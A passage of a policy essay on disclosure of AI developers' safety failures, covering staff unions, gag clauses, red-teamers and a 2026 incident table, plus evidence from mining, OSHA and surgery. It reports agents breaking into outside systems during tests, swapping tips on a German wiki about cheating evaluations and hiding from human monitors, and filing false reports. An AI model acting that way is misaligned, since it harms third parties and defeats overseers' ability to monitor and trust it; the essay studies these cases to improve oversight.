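- a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds

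In ZNetwork's *AI workers against the war machine*, a DeepMind employee added that the union would also seek assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

Two of the staff's ideas come close to a request for safety records. The first is an ethics body, which could not do much without access to internal documents, though the workers have not said which ones it should see. The second is one researcher's hope, described to Nolan, that staff might gain influence through a seat in the company's ethics reviews, AI reviews or decisions about deployment. Someone with that seat would presumably read test results before a launch, but the idea is not on the union's list.

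Management wants much narrower talks. The unions' formal request covered pay, hours and holidays, and LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported an understanding that business strategy and corporate governance were outside the scope of bargaining. Military contracts and model safety would be hard to fit under those headings. Recognition would still help, because even a union recognised only for pay can appoint safety representatives, who could ask for documents about risks to staff. A record of an agent attacking another company would probably fall outside their role, though.

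In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned over Google's military work and revealed that her contract barred her from criticising the company for life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had also quit, published the clause from his own agreement and said it had no exemption for whistleblowing. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he had formally complained about the clause in September and nothing had changed.

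Google responded quickly once the clause became public. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave, and by 3 November Google had removed the lifelong part from contracts for new hires. Steinhorn later reported that the company was considering changing existing contracts too.

British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a report of a danger to someone's health or safety. So the clause could not have blocked a proper whistleblowing report, but it may have deterred people from making one. "If it is not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," said one employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

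Google's staff have had mixed success in changing the company's decisions by acting together. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and Google did not renew it. In 2024 the company fired about 50 workers who had protested against a contract with Israel, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. In 2026 more than 600 signed a letter against classified military work, but Google signed a deal for it anyway. One DeepMind employee told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that management had ignored two petitions and that staff might discuss a research strike, in which they would stop improving Google's Gemini models.

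Lovely thinks researchers are unusually powerful now because companies can't train new models without them, but will lose this power if AI learns to do their work. If he is correct, staff who want the right to read safety records should negotiate for it soon.

Other unions are also trying to organise Google's workers. Kelly (2026) reported in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* that Prospect has reached an agreement with the company that lets it talk to employees across the UK. The agreement does not give the union access to records.

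### Contract red-teamers and data workers

Some of the people who know most about a model's failures don't work for the developer. Developers bring in outside red-teamers and pay other companies to supply data workers, who label harmful text and rate a model's answers. Both groups usually sign confidentiality agreements. When OpenAI invited experts to join its red-teaming network in 2023, it warned them that projects were often subject to such agreements or might stay confidential indefinitely.

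A red-teamer may find a dangerous weakness, report it and never learn whether the developer fixed it. If the developer later plays down the problem in its system card, the red-teamer may be one of very few outsiders who can tell, but can't say so without risking a lawsuit or the loss of future work. A right of reply would help. The developer could show red-teamers its summary of their findings before publication and let them say publicly whether it is fair, without revealing how the attack works.

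Data workers resemble Morantz's miners more closely, because the work itself can hurt them. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that the outsourcing company Sama had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, and that some described lasting distress. A few months later, and three years before the drive at DeepMind, more than 150 people who had worked on AI systems and social media for outsourcing companies voted in Nairobi to form a union.

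Data workers suffer injuries from their work, which gives them a stronger claim to some records than software engineers have. A union could reasonably ask what material its members would see, how much of it they would see, and what the company knew about the effects. Injury logs are a poor substitute for this information. In the United States, for example, employers log a mental illness only if the worker volunteers a health professional's opinion that the job caused it.

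Outsourcing further weakens the claim. A union normally bargains with its members' employer, so a union of Sama workers would have bargained with Sama, which would not have had OpenAI's incident reports. SB 53's whistleblower protections also cover the developer's employees but not its contractors. A law that gave access only to the developer's own staff would exclude contracted workers, who have the least money and the fewest other ways to be heard.

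### Shares, indifference and leaks

Critics of worker access object that AI staff have a financial reason to keep quiet. Many employees own shares or hold awards that they will receive only if they stay. A published incident could cost them a lot of money, so they may read an alarming report and decide that management has the problem under control. OpenAI's old exit terms worked because employees cared about their shares.

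The objection is a fair reason not to rely on workers alone, but it applies even more to executives, who usually own more shares and already see the records. A union could choose representatives who hold few shares, or bring in an outside expert, as German works councils can.

Another worry is that staff may care less about safety than their managers do. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, one commenter had that impression from talking to employees at major developers, but admitted having little data. Another compared AI staff to fossil-fuel workers and police officers, whose unions often put members' interests ahead of the public's. A union might well want its employer to release products faster.

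A third commenter replied that managers gain from appearing careful but also from taking risks, since the company keeps most of the profit while everyone shares the danger. Ordinary workers gain less from speed and may lose their jobs to automation. This is plausible for staff without shares, but it doesn't describe well-paid researchers.

Both arguments are guesses about the average worker, but access can help even if most workers are indifferent, because a single reader who notices a pattern can raise it. The majority's attitude matters much more if the union has to decide whether to strike over the problem. DeepMind's union has so far focused on military contracts, which suggests that a union might do little with safety records unless its members made them a priority.

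A union could also have a conflict of interest. Incident records often contain workers' mistakes, such as the on-call advice in June. A union that defends its members against discipline may not want to draw attention to these errors. Rules that protect workers who make honest mistakes, like those in European aviation, would ease the conflict because members would have less to fear from the record.

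Finally, more readers mean more chances of a leak, whether to the press, a rival company or a foreign government. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking a record in a given year, independently of the others. If five safety representatives can read it, the chance of a leak that year is about 0.5%. If all 1,200 people in DeepMind's London office can, the chance is about 70%. The gap between the two results would be large for any small figure.

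Giving access to a few elected representatives who sign confidentiality agreements would therefore be much safer than opening a database to the whole staff. The representatives also would not need to see everything. To judge whether managers responded properly to a red-team finding about biological weapons, a representative needs to know how serious the testers thought it was, who was told and what the company changed, but not how to make the weapon.

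## How AI developers' failures have come to light

The arguments for publication, confidential reporting and worker access all depend on developers' records containing failures that outsiders don't know about, and the incidents that surfaced in 2026 show that they do. But in several of the best-documented cases, the developer didn't know about the failure either, because its software had logged it and nobody had read the log. Requiring developers to disclose failures would have brought those cases to light only slightly sooner, while requiring them to look for failures might have done so months sooner.

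### The incidents of 2026

The table lists the main incidents apart from the Hugging Face breach, roughly in the order the public learned about them. A dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Affected party heard | Became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during hacking tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
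| Agents took unauthorised actions in tests by the UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | – | – | 4 August | The Institute |
| A Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test | – | – | – | August | Meta |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | May and June | Weeks before publication, according to unnamed staff | – | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Another Anthropic model got into outside systems during a test | January | August | – | 9 September | Anthropic |
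| An incident in a Google test | May | – | – | September | The press, then Google |
| An OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Agents tried to hack three public data sites | 25 May–21 June | – | – | 23 September | Transluce, a research lab |
| OpenAI's agents used two US agencies' data in unintended ways | – | – | – | September | OpenAI |
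| Agents tried to hack an American and a Canadian government site | – | – | – | 30 September | Transluce |
| An Anthropic model sent police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | The police |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | The New York Times, then Anthropic |

Developers were the first to publish in only four of these twelve cases. This count overstates their secrecy, because OpenAI had already told the Australian government about the Medicare portal, and Anthropic had told the police and the State Department about the last two incidents.

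The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published a week after its runs ended, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That is the shortest delay of any case with complete dates, but the Institute had only 122 runs to read and no product to protect.

### What Anthropic found in its own logs

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own hacking tests. It saw signs of unexpected internet access that day and stopped the tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

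All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the roughly one hour it was online.

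The earliest of these incidents went unnoticed for about three months. Once Anthropic found them, it took three days to notify the organisations and three more to publish. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. Hugging Face noticed its own intruder, but the other two cases suggest that a developer can't rely on victims to complain.

Anthropic then searched far more widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company selected 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into outside systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. The July review of more than 140,000 runs had not found it, so even a large search can give false reassurance.

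The Next Web points out that few developers could afford a search this large. The cost is a problem for smaller companies, but Anthropic could have watched for the problem at the time rather than searching for it afterwards. The company wrote that real-time monitoring, or a proper check of internet access before the tests began, would have helped to expose the problem sooner.

Anthropic said that neither it nor Irregular had been aware of the misconfiguration before the review, and outsiders mostly have to take its word for that. Rep. Casar had asked whether anyone at either company saw anomalous activity, such as unexpected network traffic, before 23 July. That is a slightly different question, because an engineer could have seen odd traffic without working out the cause, much as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. Casar complained in a follow-up letter from his office that Anthropic's reply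 had not addressed his question. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October came from a search for milder cases. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) gives unusually precise dates for one of them, a false murder tip, citing the Philadelphia police. Anthropic found the tip 72 days after it was sent, and the police heard about it nine days later. No detective ever saw the message because the website's spam filter had caught it.

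The visa applications are harder to date. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025 and the last to May 2026, while Hoefer mentions only May and August. If PJ Media is right, Anthropic took more than a year to notice the first batch.

Anthropic's October report did not name the organisations involved. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, says the company left the names out because some of the organisations asked it to. Victims may have their own reasons for wanting secrecy, and a rule requiring full publication would override those reasons.

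### What OpenAI knew about the German wiki

What happened on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, is the clearest case of a developer knowing about an incident and not telling the public. Users had made only about 20 edits to the site in the previous decade. AI agents then made more than 15,000, using its pages to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding from human monitors.

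Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, found the activity in late August by searching the open web. They had no inside information, and The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* rightly called their evidence against OpenAI circumstantial. About half the accounts had names that hinted at OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many others use. Reuters published the story on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed it the next day and acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

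Most of what is known about OpenAI's silence comes from *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but this leaves open whether executives did. The company did not say when it learned of the incident.

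The wiki's records suggest an earlier date. The agents' activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, and the outside researchers concluded that employees had probably noticed the agents and shut them down. If the researchers are right, somebody at OpenAI knew 74 days before the public did, though that person may have been an engineer who fixed the problem and never told the company's leaders. The agents' work may also simply have ended at about that time.

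After the Hugging Face breach, Casar and another member of Congress, Pat Ryan, asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. If the employees' account is accurate, OpenAI already knew about the wiki incident and withheld it from legislators who had asked about such cases.

In its defence, OpenAI said the wiki incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting unintended model behaviour. It promised to publish a disclosure framework. The company has a point about the lack of a standard. American law did not require a report, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the incident didn't fit neatly into the categories in Europe's Code of Practice either.

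OpenAI did, however, send the European Commission a report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when it had received the report. If it arrived before Reuters published, European officials knew about the incident while American legislators and the public did not. In that case, confidential reporting would have worked as intended but still would not have helped the wiki's moderators, who had been deleting the agents' pages since June.

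The Next Web accuses OpenAI of publishing general risks while withholding specific incidents. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra, for example, it said that the model sometimes tries to evade human oversight, but it did not disclose what happened on the wiki, where agents had already done this. The warning concerned a newer model, but the criticism is mostly fair because readers couldn't tell from the warning that agents had spent weeks on a stranger's website.

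The same article claims, too broadly, that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had ever found a breakout through automated detection. An automatic alert on 19 July started the investigation that led OpenAI to Hugging Face. The claim is true of the wiki, though, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent meant to be doing medical research online got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and reached both public and non-public files. Officials said that the portal holds no individual medical information and that Medicare's underlying systems were safe. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident, as Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports.

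Those 84 days could be evidence of concealment or of poor monitoring. OpenAI may have discovered the intrusion in June and not told the Australian government for most of the summer. It may instead have discovered the intrusion on 8 September, in which case it told the government promptly but had failed to notice its own agent's intrusion for almost three months. OpenAI notified Australia six days after Reuters published the wiki story, so the publicity may have prompted the company to search its logs, but the timing could also be a coincidence.

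A developer should have to report when it discovered an incident, with evidence for that date. Otherwise, a regulator can't tell whether to demand faster reporting or better monitoring.

The Australian government also took 13 days to tell the public. It may have needed the time to check what the agent had reached, but supporters of confidential reporting should expect officials to add their own delay.

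### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

A search of Meta's logs would not have revealed this, because the chatbots would have been following the rules. A parent or researcher who saw such a conversation would probably have taken it for a malfunction. Only the document could show that Meta's staff had approved it. The case is good evidence that secrecy can hide decisions as well as accidents, and that a company may reverse a decision when a reporter asks about it.

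Leaks are an unreliable safeguard, though, because they depend on an insider willing to risk a career and a reporter able to check the story. Nobody knows how many similar documents have stayed inside AI companies.

### How Transluce dated the agents' activity

Outsiders can sometimes find an incident without access to the developer's records, because agents leave traces on other people's websites. Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, used the records of urlquery.net, a security service that visits a web address on a user's behalf and keeps a dated report, which is often public. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents.

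Cable and colleagues could compare the urlquery requests with the activity on the wiki, which OpenAI had confirmed came from its own agents. Thousands of the requests sought data from the same sources as the wiki agents and used the same unusual technique. They also dropped sharply on the same day as the wiki activity. Cable and colleagues then searched older records for the technique. It appeared in large numbers from mid-April, and the first example was on 6 March 2026, when an agent was trying to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics.

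The date of 6 March is about two months before any of the three incidents Transluce used for comparison: the Hugging Face breach, the wiki, and an attack on RubyGems, a public library of software, which began on 5 May. OpenAI's own account of the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach goes back to late May. Anthropic had by then disclosed its incident from January, so 6 March was not the earliest known date across all developers.

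Cable and colleagues found weaker signs from November 2025, in bursts of simpler requests for theme-park statistics and Thai government data. They were less confident that the same agents had made these requests. They suggest that agents may have learned the later behaviour over one or more training runs, but say they can't prove it.

The records also contained three hacking attempts, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents appeared to be doing ordinary research and turned to hacking when they couldn't get the data. None of the attempts seems to have succeeded. The researchers directly linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the OpenAI agents from the wiki, but not the attempt on the New Mexico library.

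A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from a Portuguese web archive. It reports failed attempts to hack a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada, but no case in which an agent obtained non-public information. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases. OpenAI was still investigating the attempt on the department's site. It separately disclosed that its agents had used public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and reached public Census Bureau data with credentials they found online.

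Volunteers have also searched for agent activity. Within hours of the wiki story, a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, told his own AI agent to look elsewhere for the odd names and phrases in the published data. He belongs to an online group called Swarmchasers, which says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

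All this work finds only agents that resemble the ones people have already caught and that happened to use a site with public records. An agent that chose ordinary names and left no posts would be very hard to spot. Transluce also can't see private scans, so it could not rule out that some of the hacking attempts had succeeded.

Public traces of AI failures also don't always lead back to a developer. In October, Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, written by volunteers, reported that models including MiniMax M3, GLM 5 and Grok 4.5 had tried to get around checks on an American environmental agency's website during benchmark tests. Customers and researchers run benchmarks too, so the company that trained a model may have no record of what happened, and a law that covers only developers would miss such cases.

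Transluce's work was still useful because it gave the public a date that OpenAI had not provided, and it published the data so that others could check it. But Transluce could not find out what instructions the agents had received, whether anyone at OpenAI had seen an alert, or how many similar runs had left no public trace, because that information is in OpenAI's logs.

### What companies tell their investors

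Companies' SEC filings offer another way to test whether they admit AI failures. Companies registered with the SEC must describe in these filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether the filings had warned of the kinds of harm that AI systems later caused.

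Researchers combined three public databases into a list of 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the systems involved. An AI model sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human's (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

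For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed reports both before and after. The researchers checked whether the earlier filings mentioned that type of risk, and whether the company mentioned it in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself.

| Risk type disclosed before the incident? | Disclosed afterwards? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
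| Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

Two examples from November 2024 show how incidents can be matched to the risks that companies disclose to investors. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about and warned them about again afterwards. Changes to Google's search engine also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, but no filing mentioned that type of risk.

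The companies covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed or someone attacked it, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because a faulty product costs its maker money, whereas no single person can sue over damage to public debate.

A company that lists many risks in its filings will match some incidents by chance, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, an average of 54% of system failures had an earlier warning, compared with 62% in the real data. For harms to society, the figures were 29% and 1%. The filings therefore weren't much better than chance at anticipating system failures. The evidence that companies leave out harms to society is much stronger.

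Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in securities filings. This count leaves out incidents they disclosed only elsewhere, such as on a blog, so the total they disclosed may be higher.

The main finding, that half the incidents belonged to a type the company never disclosed, depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. The share falls to 42% with seven broad types instead of 24, and it is still 26% if any mention of any AI harm counts as a match. Companies have also improved. With the 24 types, the share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

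However, a match may give investors little information. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already become real. After most incidents that fell under an existing warning, the company either left the wording unchanged or made changes unrelated to the risk. The absence of a match doesn't prove wrongdoing either, since an incident can be serious for its victims but too small to matter to a huge company's investors.

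The study's biggest gap for frontier developers is that it includes only companies that file with the SEC. OpenAI doesn't, yet the databases link it to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The study also starts from incidents that are already public, mostly through the news, so it can show that companies tell investors little about known failures but not how many failures are still unknown.

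### Why known incidents can't give a rate

The number of known incidents depends on four things:

known incidents = number of runs × incident rate × share detected × share disclosed

For most developers, outsiders know only the figure on the left. Suppose two developers each run a million tests, with invented numbers for the rest:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 1,000 |
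| Share detected | 80% | 10% |
| Share of those disclosed | 100% | 50% |
| Incidents the public knows about | 80 | 50 |

Developer B has ten times as many incidents but looks safer. Concealment explains only a small part of the difference. B never noticed 900 of its 1,000 incidents, and it hid 50 of the 100 it detected. If it disclosed every incident it detected, the public would still hear about only 100.

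Trends over time are just as unreliable. Far more incidents became public after July 2026 than before, but companies and volunteers also started looking for them then. Counts for recent months will tend to be too low because incidents can take months to find. Anthropic needed 72 days to find one and more than six months to find another. Some incidents from autumn 2026 are probably recorded in logs that nobody has read yet.

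Two of the cases in the first table do include the number of runs, and their rates differ by a factor of almost 2,000. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute saw unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or about 8%. In its July review, Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%.

This doesn't mean that the Institute's agents were 2,000 times as dangerous, because the Institute deliberately gave them internet access, while Anthropic's models were supposed to have none. The Institute also counted a wider range of behaviour, such as inventing identities to try to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code, which the programmer refused to do. Each figure describes one set of tests, and neither measures how often agents misbehave in general. Lemieux and Abouzeid make a similar point about the 18 incidents they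 analysed, which include only behaviour that somebody observed and chose to disclose.

Ecologists can estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two counts, and the same method could in principle work for incidents. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, another finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's incidents, so its 15 are probably about a quarter of the total. That would make about 60 incidents, of which the two teams together found 30 and missed about 30.

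The method works only if the teams search independently and every incident is equally easy to find. The 2026 searches met neither condition. Transluce and the Swarmchasers both started from the wiki data and looked for similar agents, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would come out too low. It would also leave out incidents that happened entirely inside a company's network, where no outsider can search.

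## Whether publication makes companies safer

Nobody can yet measure whether publishing AI incidents makes AI developers safer, but researchers have measured the effects of publicity in mining, surgery and a few other fields. The main difficulty is that companies usually fix something after an accident whether or not the public hears about it, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of publicity. The better studies compare companies that faced publicity with similar ones that didn't.

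### Safety records in mine owners' financial reports

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The section required mine owners registered with the SEC to list serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. They also had to announce any "imminent danger order", which is more serious than an ordinary citation, within four business days. These rules applied even if an event was too small to matter to investors.

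The government's mine-safety regulator already published this information on its website, usually within a day. But mines often belonged to subsidiaries, so it took some work to find out how safe a parent company's mines were. The law therefore made records that were already public easier to notice. Releasing secret records might have a different effect.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines belonging to 151 registered companies with mines whose owners were not registered, from 2002 to 2013. They used a method called difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical case, injuries fall from 10 to 7 at mines whose owners had to disclose, and from 10 to 9 at the others. Something other than disclosure probably explains the fall of 1 that both groups shared, so the estimated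 effect of disclosure is the remaining fall of 2.

They estimated that disclosure reduced citations by 11% and injuries by 13%. They counted only injuries that killed or permanently disabled a miner or kept one off work for at least a week, because mines are unlikely to hide those. But coal miners at the disclosing companies also produced about 7% less coal per hour, which raised labour costs by roughly 0.9% of revenue.

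Minor citations and injuries fell along with serious citations. If inspectors had gone easier on registered companies once a serious citation meant bad publicity, by downgrading serious citations to minor ones, minor citations should have risen. Lenient inspectors also wouldn't explain the fall in injuries.

A bigger doubt is that the disaster itself may have frightened mine owners into being careful. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran et al., 2015) found that accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18 to 80% in the second year after a disaster. That fear would distort the comparison only if it affected registered owners more than the others. Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 mine disaster, which led to a law that applied to every mine, and found that both groups responded similarly. This is reassuring, although registered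 companies may have felt more pressure in 2010 than in 2006.

Investors probably contributed to the improvement. When a company announced an imminent danger order, its share price fell by an average of 0.4% over two days, or about 2% if it was the company's first announcement. Before the law, when these orders appeared only on the regulator's website, share prices barely moved. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings in a company in quarters when it announced an order. The share-price evidence is weaker than the evidence on injuries, because it comes from only about 200 announcements and several of the results are borderline.

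### Press releases about workplace fines

Publicity about one company can also change how others behave. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases from OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. It did not announce the cutoffs.

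A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but OSHA was more likely to publicise the first. Johnson therefore compared what inspectors later found at the neighbours of workplaces on either side of the cutoff. A neighbour was another workplace in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Johnson (2017) set out the calculation in an earlier draft:

1. Inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at the neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff.
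2. OSHA did not follow its rule strictly. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points.
3. The effect of a press release itself was therefore 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.7 violations.
4. The neighbours of workplaces below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, so a press release reduced violations by about 73%.

Serious accidents also fell. Over the next three years, the neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff had 47% fewer inspections triggered by a death or by three or more workers going to hospital. These accidents are rare, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

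Johnson also tested a series of made-up cutoffs and, as expected, found no effect, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of the method. There were signs that the publicised companies themselves improved, but Johnson called this evidence "suggestive" because the sample was small.

The most quoted result is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. This figure calls for caution, because Johnson's 2017 draft put it at 40 or more. The draft estimated a 73% fall in violations, the same fall that *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports from the published version, so the difference probably lies in how Johnson converted violations into inspections.

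Neighbouring workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that workers with bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions, so employers try to avoid such publicity. This suggests that publication may work best where workers have bargaining power. The Trump administration ended the policy in 2017, according to *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020), an Insurance Journal opinion piece that called for its return.

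### A public audit of face-analysis software

Researchers have also studied publicity about AI products, though much simpler ones than today's frontier models. In 2018, the Gender Shades audit tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. It named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin.

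In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three products in August 2018 on the same photos of members of parliament. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other group.

For comparison, the researchers tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 31% of the time, and Kairos's 23%. The companies the first audit had named did much better overall.

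The main weakness is that the first audit did not include Amazon or Kairos. They may have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of publicity. The companies in the first audit may also have tuned their software for photos like those in the test. Buolamwini had also led the first audit, so she was assessing the impact of her own work.

Still, within months, three companies all made their largest improvement for the group that the audit had highlighted, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

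### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Publishing results can also improve scores without improving safety. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of risk that the adjustments missed. A surgeon could therefore get a better score by turning away very sick patients.

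This can mislead. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people need bypass surgery. Of these, 800 are fairly healthy and have a 2% chance of dying if they have surgery. The other 200 are very sick and have a 10% chance of dying if they have surgery and a 20% chance if they don't.

| | Surgeons operate on everyone | Surgeons turn away the very sick |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the healthier patients | 16 | 16 |
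| Deaths among the very sick | 20 | 40 |
| Total deaths | 36 | 56 |
| Published death rate for surgery | 3.6% | 2.0% |

The published figure improves by almost half while 20 more people die. Adjusting the figure for how ill patients are would reduce the distortion, but only as far as the state can measure their illness.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by studying everyone over 65 who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons who turned patients away could hardly affect who was in this group. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states between 1987 and 1994.

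After the report cards came out, more patients had bypass surgery, but surgeons operated on healthier people. Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals gave some severely ill patients less effective treatments instead. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. One benefit was that patients became better matched to hospitals. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for the operation because of the report cards.

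Earlier studies of New York had concluded the opposite, that report cards dramatically improved care. But these mostly covered patients who had surgery, so the better results could have come from healthier patients rather than better surgeons. The finding by Dranove and colleagues is more convincing, though it covers only the first few years. Hospitals may have improved later, and something else may have changed in the two states at the same time.

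AI developers could improve their published records without making their models safer by choosing tests that their models are likely to pass. If the public judged developers by the number of dangerous abilities that red-teamers found, a developer could also hire fewer red-teamers or give them less time.

### Unreported injuries and routine warnings

Companies can also make their safety records look better by leaving out incidents. Morantz's coal-mine study suggested that non-union mines underreported minor injuries, although union mines may actually have had more of them. The study did not measure how many injuries went unreported or test the effect of publication.

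Incidents can go unreported even when managers don't falsify anything. Christensen and colleagues note that workers who receive bonuses for a good safety record may choose not to report minor injuries. An AI developer that rewarded its teams for having few incidents could create the same problem. For example, an engineer might decide that a strange alert was probably nothing and close it.

Companies can also disclose so much that their warnings become uninformative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American companies' warnings to investors about the risk of being hacked. Companies that disclosed this risk used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, so investors could learn something useful from the warnings. In 2011, the SEC issued guidance that led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it. After that, the link between warnings and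 later breaches weakened.

This research compared the same kind of warning before and after the guidance, so other changes could have contributed to the result. For instance, hackers may have begun to attack a wider range of companies. The research also measured how informative the warnings were, not whether companies became easier to hack. Even so, a law that asked AI developers only to list possible dangers could easily lead them all to publish the same list.

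### Who produced the records

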